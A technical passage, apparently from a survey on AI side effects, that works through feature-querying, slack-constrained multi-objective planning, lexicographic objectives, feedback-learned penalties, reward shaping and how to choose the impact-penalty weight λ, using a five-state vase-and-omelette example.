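A designer who can't supply a distribution over possible rewards may still be able to answer a simple question, such as whether the agent may break the vase. Two research groups have built MDP models that use such answers. In one group's model, the agent asks which parts of the environment it may change. In the other's, the agent learns a side-effect penalty from people's feedback and may give up at most a fixed amount of task reward to reduce that penalty.

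### Free, locked and unknown features

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses a factored MDP, in which each state is a list of features, such as the agent's position, whether a door is open and whether a carpet is clean. The agent knows it may change some features (called free) and must never change others (called locked). The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until someone tells it otherwise.

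A safely optimal policy earns the most reward among the policies that never visit a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. A linear program can find it. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The program maximizes

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), summing over all states and actions

where x must fit the transition probabilities and equal 0 in every state with a forbidden change.

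In the five-state room, the agent's position is free, and the vase or the eggs are unknown. The agent therefore takes the detour in one task and gives up on the omelette in the other, as it did under the hard constraint on being able to return. But here, if a person says that the eggs are free, the agent breaks them and gets 9. The model distinguishes the two tasks by whether the change is permitted, although both changes are equally permanent.

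The rule is also stricter than a ban on irreversible change. An agent that opens a door and then closes it breaks the rule, because it passes through a state where the door is open. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest a further category of revertible features, which the agent may change if it restores them by the end.

### Choosing what to ask

Asking about every unknown feature would burden the user, and many of the answers would not change what the agent does. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, an agent has to reach a switch quickly. The fastest route dirties a carpet. The next two each move a box and open an inner door, and the slowest goes around the boxes and opens the same door. No good route touches the third box or the outside door, so the agent needn't ask about them.

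A feature is relevant if the agent's best policy would change it under some possible set of answers. To find the relevant features, the agent first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change, and its plan crosses the carpet. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which adds a box and the door to the relevant features. It keeps locking combinations of the features found so far until no new ones turn up. It can skip a combination if a plan made with only some of those features locked already leaves the others unchanged. In the example, the agent can skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features. Zhang and colleagues prove that the search finds every policy the agent could end up preferring, although the number of combinations can double with each relevant feature.

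Suppose the agent may interrupt the user only once, to ask about k features. Let u(Q, C) be the return of the safely optimal policy after the agent asks about the set Q, when the features in C are in fact free. The maximum regret of asking about Q is

MR(Q) = the largest u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C), over all sets C and all sets Q′ of k relevant features

and the agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. For example, suppose that one agent faces both five-state tasks and can ask about one feature. If it asks about the vase, it may miss out on 9 because the eggs were free all along. If it asks about the eggs, it can miss out on at most 0.9, so it asks about the eggs. This rule needs no probabilities, but it prepares for the worst case even if that case is very unlikely.

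Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random 6 by 6 grids with 10 carpets. It matched an exhaustive search in much less time. It beat a greedy method by the most when the agent could ask about 4 features and 10 were relevant. When the agent could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions did well. A poor choice of question can't make the agent less safe, because a feature becomes free only if the user says so.

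### When no safe policy is known

In the omelette task, the agent can't do anything useful until someone gives it permission. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers this case. The agent asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy that reaches the goal or proves that none exists. It tries to ask the fewest questions on average, which requires an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free to change.

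Suppose two routes lead to a switch. Both change feature 1, while one also changes feature 2 and the other feature 3. The features are free with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. An agent that starts with the feature most likely to be free asks 2.24 questions on average. It does better to start with feature 1, because a refusal rules out both routes at once:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

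Zhang and colleagues generalise this by treating the search as two set-cover problems. The agent has proved that no safe policy exists once every candidate route includes a locked feature. It has found a safe policy once every blocking set, meaning a minimal set of features that would block all the routes if locked, includes a free feature. The blocking sets in the example are feature 1 alone, and features 2 and 3 together. A simple heuristic picks the feature expected to make the most progress on both problems, and a slower one estimates how many questions would remain. If features 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 of being free, the simple heuristic needs 2.71 questions on average and the slower one 2.09. On grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both came close to the best possible average. Finding the exact best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets.

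Both papers assume that only the agent changes the features. If something else could change them too, a locked feature such as "sushi on the belt" would give the agent the same reason to interfere as the starting-state baseline does.

### A fixed allowance for lost task reward

A yes or no about each feature can't express every preference. Someone might accept some dirt on a rug if keeping it clean would make the job take ten times as long. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, limit how much the task may suffer. They extend this work in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). The agent has a task reward and a separate penalty for side effects, and it minimises the penalty among the policies π that satisfy

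V(s₀) − V_π(s₀) ≤ δ

Here V(s₀) is the optimal task return from the start and V_π(s₀) is the task return of π. The slack δ is in the same units as the task reward, so no one has to decide how many minutes a dirty rug is worth. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced slack in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* and applied it to semi-autonomous driving.

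Once the agent knows which actions cause side effects, it can calculate how much slack it needs to avoid them all. It solves the task with and without those actions and takes the difference between the two returns. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that this is the smallest slack that is enough. In the vase task it is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. In the omelette task no policy succeeds without breaking eggs, so the algorithm outputs infinity and the user has to choose a slack.

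Suppose the penalty counts broken eggs as well as broken vases, and the agent takes one fixed action in each state. A slack of at least 0.9 lets the agent take the detour. Refusing to make the omelette loses 9 units of task reward, so an agent with a slack below 9 must still make it. Any slack of at least 0.9 but below 9 therefore works for both tasks. If the agent could randomise, a slack of 4.5 would let it make the omelette only half the time.

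The 2022 paper also gives a much stricter rule that applies the slack one action at a time. The agent may take an action only if its task Q-value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best. These losses can't add up to more than δ, even if the agent incurs one at every step. But the detour loses its 0.9 in a single step, and a slack of 0.9 allows only 0.09 per step, so the agent would need a slack of 9 to take the detour. With that much slack it could also do nothing forever in the omelette task, because each no-op loses exactly 0.9. Under this rule, no slack handles both tasks unless people tell the agent that breaking the eggs is fine. The proof about the smallest slack therefore applies to the limit on total return, not to the rule for single actions.

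Slack also limits the loss of task reward without requiring that the loss be worthwhile, so the agent will give up all the reward that the slack allows for even a tiny reduction in side effects.

### What strict priority assumes

With no slack, this is a lexicographic objective, so the agent compares policies by task return first and uses side effects only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows which preferences such an objective can represent. Ordinary expected utility requires an axiom called continuity. Under this axiom, if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some gamble between p and r must be exactly as good as q. If preferences satisfy the other standard axioms but not continuity, the reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority.

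In the paper's main case, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. The agent then maximises its probability of avoiding that outcome and considers reward only when choosing between equally safe options. If the outcome is a broken vase, the agent would give up any amount of reward to lower the risk by one in a billion. Almost every action in a real room changes the risk slightly, so reward would rarely affect its choices.

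An agent that strictly ranks doing the task and avoiding breakage does badly on one of the two five-state tasks, whichever goal it puts first. It breaks the vase to save one step if the task comes first, and never makes the omelette if avoiding breakage does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* therefore recommends lexicographic (strictly ranked) objectives only where people would refuse any trade-off. Their advantage there over limits on expected cost is that, with discounting, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, whereas an agent with a cost limit may have to randomise.

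Slack makes some trades possible, but these axioms no longer justify the resulting choices. Suppose the slack is 0.9 and the agent can break one vase for a return of 9 or none for 8.1. It breaks none, because 8.1 is within the slack. If we add an option that breaks two vases and returns 9.5, breaking none returns 1.4 less than the best option, which is more than the slack allows, so the agent breaks one vase. Adding an option the agent doesn't choose has changed its choice between the original two, which no fixed ranking of outcomes can produce.

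Lexicographic objectives are also hard to learn. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain that earlier methods had no guarantees because the Bellman equation, the recursion behind ordinary Q-values, doesn't apply to these objectives. Some agents trained with those methods never reached the goal. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) let the order of priorities depend on the context, so an agent could put the task first in a kitchen and protecting the vase first in a museum.

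### Learning the penalty from feedback

The agents of Saisubramanian and colleagues start with no knowledge of side effects. They collect feedback, train a model that predicts the penalty in other states, and then plan again within the slack. The researchers tested this on 15 by 15 grids. One agent pushes a box across a floor where some surfaces are easily damaged. The other drives a car that splashes water if it crosses puddles fast. Mild side effects have a penalty of 5 and severe ones, such as splashing a pedestrian, 10. Each test allowed up to 7,000 queries, and gave these results when the agent could avoid all side effects:

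| Feedback | What the agent learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | large reduction with 500 queries |
| Strict approval | a "no" for any side effect | large reduction with 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | a "no" only for severe side effects | mild side effects remain |
| Corrections | a person who stops the agent and names a better action | needs few samples |
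| Demonstrations | differences between its plan and a person's | extra demonstrations don't always help |
| Exploration | penalties for its own actions, 10%, 50% or 90% of them random | works at all three rates |

When some damage was unavoidable, the researchers set the slack to 15% of the task's expected cost. Strict approval then did worse, because the agent couldn't tell mild damage from severe. They also tried a fixed penalty weight λ, similar to the one in relative reachability. It did badly with a learned penalty but sometimes came close to optimal with the true penalty. They only tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9, so this is weak evidence against using λ.

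All the feedback methods performed worse when the agent's state left out the surface type or the puddles. Such an agent cannot distinguish pushing a box over a rug from pushing it over bare floor, so the feedback seems contradictory.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes how to learn the penalty from several forms of feedback. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) applies feedback and slack to teams of agents.

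### Moving the vase

A person could also move the vase instead of changing the agent. In the five-state room, the agent would then take the short route for a return of 9 and break nothing. If a broken vase does 0.5 of harm per step, as before, breaking it does 4.5 of discounted harm, so moving it is worthwhile if the person loses less than 4.5 by doing so. This doesn't help with the omelette, because the eggs have to break.

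*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives an algorithm in which a person changes the environment to reduce the agent's side effects. The agent shows the person some sample runs of its plan. The person picks the change with the largest reduction in the side-effect penalty, minus the cost of making the change, and the agent plans again. The algorithm discards any change that would make the agent lose more task reward than its slack allows or that fails to reduce side effects. Side effects are never worse than in the original environment, but some may remain. If the change affects only features that the agent's policy doesn't depend on, as when the person covers a rug, the agent's plan stays the same.

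In a box-pushing test with 24 possible changes, a person would need to see at most five sample runs to find a change that prevented all side effects. Shaping also works for many agents at once. In a simulation with up to 300 cars, filling a pothole helped every car that used the road, while feedback would have required someone to supervise each car.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about this, with 180 valid responses for each scenario. About 74% said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% said they would install a pothole sensor in a self-driving car. However, 77% said they would tolerate the household robot's side effects anyway.

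### How much people have to do

The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues requires a baseline and a suitable λ, but users don't have to answer questions about which features may change. The feature-query method asks at most a few such questions per task. It also needs someone to describe the environment in features that the user understands, and it can't protect anything that the description leaves out.

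Learning a penalty from feedback takes far more work. Random queries and strict approval needed about 500 answers in the box-pushing test, where the penalty depended only on whether the agent was pushing the box and what surface it was on. A person could have stated that rule in a sentence. Learning from corrections takes fewer answers, but someone has to watch the agent the whole time.

Feedback is also a risky way to learn about permanent damage. A correction prevents the damage only if the person steps in before the vase breaks, and an agent that learns by exploring has to break a vase to find out that it matters. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and suggest that the agent explore in a simulator when real exploration would be dangerous. The designer then has to build the penalty for a broken vase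 into the simulator, and so has to anticipate that side effect.

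## When a penalty keeps the right policy optimal

An ideal penalty would keep the best policy optimal when the specified reward is the true one, and would make the truly best policy optimal when the specified reward leaves something out. It would also keep plenty of value attainable if the designer later corrects the reward. No penalty can do all of this for every reward, but we can work out how close each model comes.

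Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy π under the specified reward, and C(π) its expected discounted total penalty, both measured from the starting state. The penalized agent maximizes

J(π) − λC(π)

### How large λ can be when the reward is correct

Suppose the specified reward is the true one and π is optimal for it. With the penalty added, π remains optimal if and only if every alternative π′ satisfies

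J(π) − λC(π) ≥ J(π′) − λC(π′)

or, rearranged,

λ × [C(π) − C(π′)] ≤ J(π) − J(π′)

The right side is never negative, because π is optimal. An alternative with the same or a larger total penalty therefore can't overtake π at any λ. For every alternative with a smaller total penalty, dividing gives

λ ≤ [J(π) − J(π′)] / [C(π) − C(π′)]

π stays optimal exactly when, for every alternative policy with a smaller total penalty, λ is at most the return lost by switching to it divided by the penalty saved.

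In the omelette task, leaving the eggs whole loses 9 and avoids a penalty of 0.6 under stepwise relative reachability, so the limit is 9/0.6 = 15. Waiting a few steps before breaking the eggs shrinks the return and the penalty in the same proportion, so the limit is the same. For Turner and colleagues' agents, finishing earned 1 and had a scaled penalty of 1, so the limit was 1.

If the MDP is finite and the penalty depends only on the state and action, there is always some λ above 0 that keeps an optimal policy optimal. Any policy with a smaller total penalty than the least-penalized optimal policy must have a strictly lower return. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the smallest ratio of return lost to penalty avoided is above 0, and any λ below it is safe. A λ this small only breaks ties between optimal policies. It can make an agent choose the route that avoids knocking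 over the sushi when two routes are equally short, but it won't make the agent take even one extra step to avoid breaking a vase.

The condition also limits how much damage the agent will do. If doing nothing has no penalty, an optimal penalized policy can't have a total penalty above

(its return − the return from doing nothing) / λ

The limit on λ is proportional to the reward. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the specified reward and λ by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the omelette gave a reward of 0.1 per step instead of 1, the limit would fall from 15 to 1.5. This makes λ values from different papers hard to compare, because their rewards differ in size. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues and 50 in the Box and Sushi experiments of Krakovna and colleagues.

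### Potential-based shaping

There is a kind of extra reward that never changes the optimal policy, however large it is. Ng, Harada and Russell identified it in 1999 while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that help an agent learn faster. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Their theorem has two halves:

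- If F has this form, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it.
- If F doesn't have this form, there are transition probabilities and a reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the reason for the first half. Along any path, the potential of each state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except the ends:

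Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summing over t = 0, …, T − 1

If the potential is bounded, the term for the last state vanishes as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), so every policy loses the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the whole ranking of policies, including which one is optimal.

A penalty of this form is useless against side effects for exactly this reason. Suppose a designer gives states with a whole vase a potential of 10 and states with a broken vase a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, breaking the vase costs the agent 10 at once, which looks like a strong deterrent. But an agent that keeps the vase whole receives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every step, and

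1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

The total penalty is 10 either way, so the agent still takes the short route. Making the potential larger raises both penalties equally. Changing the potential during training doesn't change the route either, as long as the agent uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it enters, because the terms still cancel.

The exception is a task that ends. If reaching the goal ended the episode and the designer kept the potential of 10 for an intact vase there, the agent would lose 10 on the short route but only 10 − 0.81 × 10 = 1.9 on the detour. This difference would deter the agent from taking the short route, but only because the potential left at the end rewards finishing with the vase whole. Bahrpeyma notes that the usual convention sets the potential of terminal states to zero, which removes this effect.

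The second half of the theorem, which *Robusta* (2021) states in full, suggests that any penalty able to deter damage must sometimes make the right policy suboptimal even when the reward is correct. It doesn't quite prove this for reachability penalties, because it holds F fixed while choosing the transition probabilities, and a reachability penalty changes with them.

A simpler argument works within a single environment. Suppose policy π has a larger total penalty than some alternative. Let the true reward be a small ε for every action that π would choose and zero for any other action. Then π is optimal, and any other optimal policy behaves the same way and has the same penalty. Switching to the alternative loses at most ε/(1 − γ) in reward, while the reduction in penalty doesn't depend on ε. So for any λ above 0, the agent will switch if ε is small enough. A penalty therefore keeps the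 right policy optimal for every reward only if its total is the same for every policy, and such a penalty can't prevent any damage.

### What a stepwise penalty adds up to

Stepwise penalties look very similar to potential-based shaping. Let U(s) be the weighted sum of what the agent could attain from state s, such as its average reachability of all states. Suppose the penalty subtracts gains from losses instead of counting only losses, and a no-op changes nothing. The stepwise baseline is then simply the state the agent has just left, so the penalty at step t is

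U(sₜ) − U(sₜ₊₁)

Adding this up with discounting, and collecting the terms for each state, gives

Σ γᵗ[U(sₜ) − U(sₜ₊₁)] = U(s₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹U(sₜ), where the first sum starts at t = 0 and the second at t = 1

The total penalty equals a constant minus the discounted sum of (1 − γ)U(s) over the states the agent enters, where U(s) is the value attainable from state s. An agent that minimizes the penalty therefore behaves the same as one that maximizes this sum.

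The stepwise penalty differs from potential-based shaping by a single factor of γ. With U as the potential, shaping would add γU(sₜ₊₁) − U(sₜ) at each step, and the total would be the same for every policy. Omitting the γ leaves an extra (1 − γ)U(sₜ₊₁) at each step, and all of the penalty's deterrent effect comes from this term. The term is small when γ is close to 1, but it recurs for as long as the vase stays broken.

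The derivation also connects models that started from different ideas. If U is the average discounted reachability of all states, the remainder has the same form as the future-task reward without a reference agent, which is λ(1 − γ)U(s) in each state. The two create the same incentives once λ is adjusted by a factor of γ. In the five-state room, an agent with this future-task reward solves both tasks for λ between 2.25 and 19.8. With the stepwise penalty, the range is 2.03 to 17.9, so both limits are 0.9 times as large.

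Counting only losses makes no difference to undiscounted reachability in this room. The set of states the agent can reach never grows, so there are no gains to ignore. It can matter in other environments, because an agent that repairs something would get credit only if gains count.

The absolute differences in attainable utility preservation (AUP) don't cancel in this way. With the two auxiliary rewards used earlier, the penalty is 0.094 for walking from A to M and 0.111 for walking back, though the agent ends up with all its original options.

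If the environment changes by itself, the total has another term:

Σ γᵗ[U(state after a no-op from sₜ) − U(sₜ)]

This term is the change in attainable value that would have happened anyway. When the human is about to eat the sushi, the term is negative and cancels the penalty for the lost sushi, so the agent has no reason to save it. The future-task reward achieves the same result only with its reference agent.

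That reference agent has to run from the initial state, so that the agent can't influence the baseline state. In a deterministic environment, the future-task reward includes a term for the baseline state's attainable value. With a stepwise baseline, the agent could increase this term and get more reward by keeping the sushi away from the human, since later baseline states would then include the sushi.

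### The range of λ that solves both tasks

When the specified reward omits something, the truly best policy can have a lower specified return than other policies. For it to be optimal under the penalized objective, each policy with a higher specified return must also have a larger total penalty than it does, and λ must be at least the difference in return divided by the difference in penalty. The earlier upper limit on λ still applies to policies with a smaller penalty.

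Let b be the total penalty for breaking something in the five-state room and d the total penalty for the detour. The agent avoids breaking the vase when λ is above 0.9/(b − d), and it makes the omelette when λ is below 9/b.

| Model | b, breaking | d, detour | Spares the vase if λ is above | Makes the omelette if λ is below | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, starting state | 6 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 10 |
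| Relative reachability, stepwise | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 15 | 10 |
| AUP, two auxiliary rewards | 0.567 | 0.184 | 2.35 | 15.9 | 6.8 |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0.488 | 0.088 | 2.25 | 18.5 | 8.2 |

Both relative reachability rows use undiscounted reachability. The future tasks penalty is the auxiliary reward that the agent gives up compared with staying in A.

The penalties in the first three rows apply at the step in which the agent acts. The future-task reward depends on the agent's current state, so the loss of that reward begins one step after the action. Counting the loss from the step of the action would change the range to 2.03–16.6 but not the ratio.

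A suitable λ exists exactly when 0.9/(b − d) is less than 9/b, which simplifies to

d < 0.9b

The penalty for the detour must therefore be less than 90% of the penalty for breaking the vase. This condition also ensures that the detour is better than standing still. AUP and the future-task reward have narrower ranges than undiscounted relative reachability because they also penalize harmless walking. AUP does not meet this condition with only the auxiliary reward for D.

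The width of the range also depends on how patient the agent is. For a general discount factor γ, the limits for undiscounted relative reachability are

starting state: γ(1 − γ)/0.6 to γ/0.6

stepwise: γ/0.6 to γ/(0.6(1 − γ))

At any discount, the upper limit for one baseline is the lower limit for the other, so no λ lies strictly inside both ranges. With γ = 0.99, each range spans a factor of 100, because an omelette that lasts longer is worth more while the detour still takes one step.

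The mismatch between the baselines comes from penalizing the same broken vase at every step. If the agent received a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the episode then ended, both baselines would penalize the damage once. Breaking the vase would gain 0.09 and making the omelette 0.9, so both ranges would be 0.15–1.5.

A hard constraint behaves like an infinite λ, so it lies above every range in the table.

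### Rooms in which no λ works

The shared example is an easy case for penalties because the necessary damage earns ten times as much as the needless damage and has the same penalty. Suppose instead that one task involves both kinds of damage. The omelette needs ten eggs, and the shortest way to the table goes through a vase. The agent can earn 9 by cooking and breaking the vase, 8.1 by cooking and walking round it, or 0 by doing nothing. If the vase matters enough, the agent should cook and walk round it.

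Ignoring the agent's position, the room has 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. If all the damage happens in the first step, the stepwise relative reachability penalty is

eggs only: 1 − 1/1,024 = 0.99902

eggs and vase: 1 − 1/2,048 = 0.99951

The vase adds only 0.00049, so λ must be above 0.9 × 2,048, or about 1,843, to make the agent walk round it. But walking round is better than doing nothing only if λ is below 8.1/0.99902, or about 8.1. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the agent never chooses the right policy. It switches from breaking everything to doing nothing when λ rises past about 9.

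Counting broken objects doesn't solve the problem either. With a penalty of 1 per object, sparing the vase requires a λ above 0.9, while cooking with ten eggs requires one below 0.81. The penalty would have to be smaller for an egg than for a vase, and that ranking depends on what people want.

A limit on lost task reward can succeed here. With a slack of 0.9, an agent that takes one fixed action in each state would cook and walk round the vase. But an agent that could randomize would break everything with probability 0.9 and otherwise do nothing, because that gives the same average return with a smaller average penalty.

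Lindner and colleagues describe a failure that doesn't depend on the size of the task reward. An AI system runs a chemical plant, and its penalty is the mass of waste released compared with leaving the plant off. Suppose two reactions make the product equally fast, but one releases a tonne of toxic waste and the other three tonnes of oxygen. Both earn the same return, but the oxygen reaction has the larger penalty. At any λ above 0, the system therefore chooses the toxic reaction, unless λ is so high that it shuts the plant down. Changing λ can't make it prefer the oxygen reaction.

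The same impact penalty would also discourage helpful side effects. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plant that could remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

### Why no penalty fits every true reward

No penalty can guarantee the right policy without information about the true reward. Suppose two designers write the same specified reward for the same room. One doesn't care about the vase, while the other loses 0.5 for every step in which it is broken. A penalty computed only from the environment and the specified reward gives both agents the same problem, so they choose the same policy. The short route is uniquely best for the first designer and the detour for the second, so at least one of them gets the wrong policy.

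This holds for any deviation measure, baseline or λ. It also shows that the two main aims conflict, because the λ that protects the second designer's vase makes the wrong policy optimal for the first designer, whose reward was already correct.

The mistakes aren't equally costly, however. An unnecessary detour costs the first designer 0.9, while the short route costs the second designer 3.6, the regret found earlier. If q is the probability that the vase matters this much, the detour is the better choice on average when

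3.6q > 0.9(1 − q)

which means when q is above 0.2. A penalty can therefore be a good bet without being right for everyone. Lindner and colleagues explain why the odds may favor it: people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so penalizing large changes is a rough approximation to what they want.

The argument doesn't rule out methods that get more information, such as asking whether the agent may break the vase, since the two designers would answer differently. In the delayed specification game, the distribution over possible rewards also gives the agent information, although the agent can still be wrong about any particular designer. On AXRP, Krakovna expressed doubts about impact measures that ignore human values, echoing a point by Rohin Shah. The two-designer argument proves only that such a measure can't always be right. How useful the measure is depends on which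 rewards designers have.

### What remains after a correction

A penalty can do more for a designer who will correct the reward, because it doesn't have to guess the correction. Suppose the agent is in one of three states when the designer announces how much a broken vase matters. These are the highest true returns it can still get:

| True reward for each step with a broken vase | From A | From B | From C |
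|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Loses 0.5 | 8.1 | 10 | 5 |
| Gains 0.5 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 15 |

Keeping the vase is the wrong choice in the last row, but the agent in B can still go back and break it, so it loses only 3.1 compared with being in C. An agent in C that should have kept the vase loses 5 and can't undo its choice. The difference is larger for a more patient agent. With γ = 0.99, the agent in B gets 146.5 in the last row instead of 150, while the agent in C gets 50 in the middle row instead of 100.

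Discounted reachability gives a general guarantee of this kind. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, with the same discount factor as the reward. If rewards are never negative, the agent can follow the best route to y and then act optimally, so

V(x) ≥ R(x; y) × V(y)

This holds for every non-negative reward. C is three steps from B, so an agent in B can get at least 0.729 times what it could get from C. The reachability of B from C is 0, so an agent in C has no such guarantee relative to B.

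The models differ in how firmly they preserve this value. A constraint that always requires a safe return keeps the starting state's options available, apart from the delay in getting back. Relative reachability and the future-task reward protect an average over states, and the agent will give up some of that protection if the task reward is large enough. In the omelette task, the agent breaks the eggs for every λ in the table's ranges. If the designer then decides to reward only whole eggs, the agent can no longer earn any reward. AUP preserves the attainable value of its auxiliary rewards, which protects the corrected reward only if the same changes affect both.

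These penalties account for the reward the agent misses before the correction only through λ. The delayed specification game includes this loss directly, and it gives the best policy on average when the designer's distribution over rewards is accurate.

### Choosing λ

When a penalty suits the task, λ can be read as a price. In the vase task, a true loss of c per broken step takes 9c off the return of the short route. Relative reachability charges the same amount when

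starting state: 6λ = 9c, so λ = 1.5c

stepwise: 0.6λ = 9c, so λ = 15c

A designer who thinks that c is 0.5 should therefore choose 0.75 or 7.5, both within the table's ranges. The lower limits correspond to a c of 0.1 and the upper limits to a c of 1. But this method requires a figure for the vase, which the designer could put directly into the reward. A more useful approach is to assign figures to a few familiar kinds of damage and rely on the penalty to extend them to other kinds.

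Lindner and colleagues offer two other interpretations. In the first, which is Bayesian, the penalty represents prior knowledge, and λ controls how far the specified reward can move the agent away from it. In the second, λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which the penalized problem has the same solution as a problem with a limit on total penalty. A designer could then set the limit and calculate λ from it. This can fail if the agent can't randomize. In the room with ten eggs, a limit of 0.9992 on the total penalty would make such an agent cook and walk round the vase, but no value of λ would.

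Most designers will have to search for a suitable λ. Starting high and working down, as Turner and colleagues suggest, is safer than starting low because the early agents do too little rather than too much. It is better to divide λ by a fixed factor than to subtract a fixed amount, because whether division can skip the useful range depends only on the ratio between the range's limits. Halving can't skip a range whose upper limit is more than twice its lower limit, and for every range in the table the upper limit is at least 6.8 times the lower. Starting from 100, a designer using stepwise relative reachability for the omelette task would try 50 and 25, then find that the agent starts cooking at 12.5.

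For future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues kept the highest λ at which the agent still completed its task. This rule can't show whether a suitable λ exists. In the room with ten eggs, it would give a λ just below 9. The agent would then cook the omelette but break the vase, and anyone who checked only the omelette would miss the failure.

Choosing λ by a hidden score avoids that mistake, but the score has to account for the vase. In the delayed specification game, Turner and colleagues instead derive a weight from the chance of a correction, which requires specifying a distribution over rewards. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ from observed losses, so the agent may cause some damage before λ is high enough. This is reasonable for small, frequent losses, but if there is only one vase, the designer needs the right λ before the agent reaches it.

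## Shared assumptions about inaction, state descriptions and whose options count

The five-state room is an easy test for a penalty. An agent there can stop at any moment without causing harm, its small movements have no distant effects, it can see everything that matters, and nobody else needs the room. Most of the models depend on at least one of these conditions, and real environments may not meet any of them.

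### When doing nothing causes a crash

A cleaning robot can safely stop mid-task, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that this problem is worst for the stepwise inaction baseline, which restarts from the car's latest position at every step. A baseline that starts from the initial state has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Naiff and Goel extend the objection to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm.

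The effect depends on the penalty. Suppose the car is in a bend, and a crash would lower its only auxiliary value from 10 to 1. Under attainable utility preservation (AUP) with rollouts, steering round the bend has a scaled penalty of (10 − 1)/1 = 9, while crashing has a penalty of 0. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it doesn't penalize safe steering. But it also barely penalizes hitting a parked bicycle, because a wrecked car could have reached hardly any of the states that hitting the bicycle makes unreachable. The objection is therefore strongest against AUP, which penalizes gains. It doesn't affect the return constraint, the limit on lost task reward or the delayed specification game, because none of them needs a no-op for comparison.

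Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as slowing down and pulling over. But they warn that designing such a policy takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider this an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties for continuous control.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a different baseline, a world in which the AI never turned on. A human would presumably still be driving the car in that world. To give this world a real probability, the paper imagines sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. This baseline avoids the crash, but because it diverges from the actual world at the moment the AI would have turned on, it can still encourage the agent to undo useful work.

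Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also imagine a world without the agent, but they use it to judge results instead of to compute a penalty. Their baseline value V₀ is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. Their orthogonal value V₁ is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants, such as one that picks every state at random. (Formally, the sequence is independent of the true reward and has the distribution with the shortest computer program.) For η between 0 and 1, a return V is η-catastrophic if

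V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀

The number η is roughly the share of existing benefits that the agent eliminates. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a 48 by 48 grid in which people gradually move the state towards one they like. The baseline value there is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that brings the return down to 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase also brings the return below the baseline value, but only slightly.

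An unsafe default does less harm in this role, because the agent gains nothing by imitating it. It only sets a low baseline. If nobody would otherwise be driving the car, for example, the baseline is the value of a crash, and almost any driving counts as an improvement. Marklund and colleagues also mention a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that would set a higher baseline, equal to the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human.

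### Small actions with large effects

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, so Alice wins. They argue that making the breakfast shouldn't count as a high-impact action, because many other trivial events could have swung such a close election. Naiff and Goel give a similar example in which lifting a finger eventually alters the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so a different person is born.

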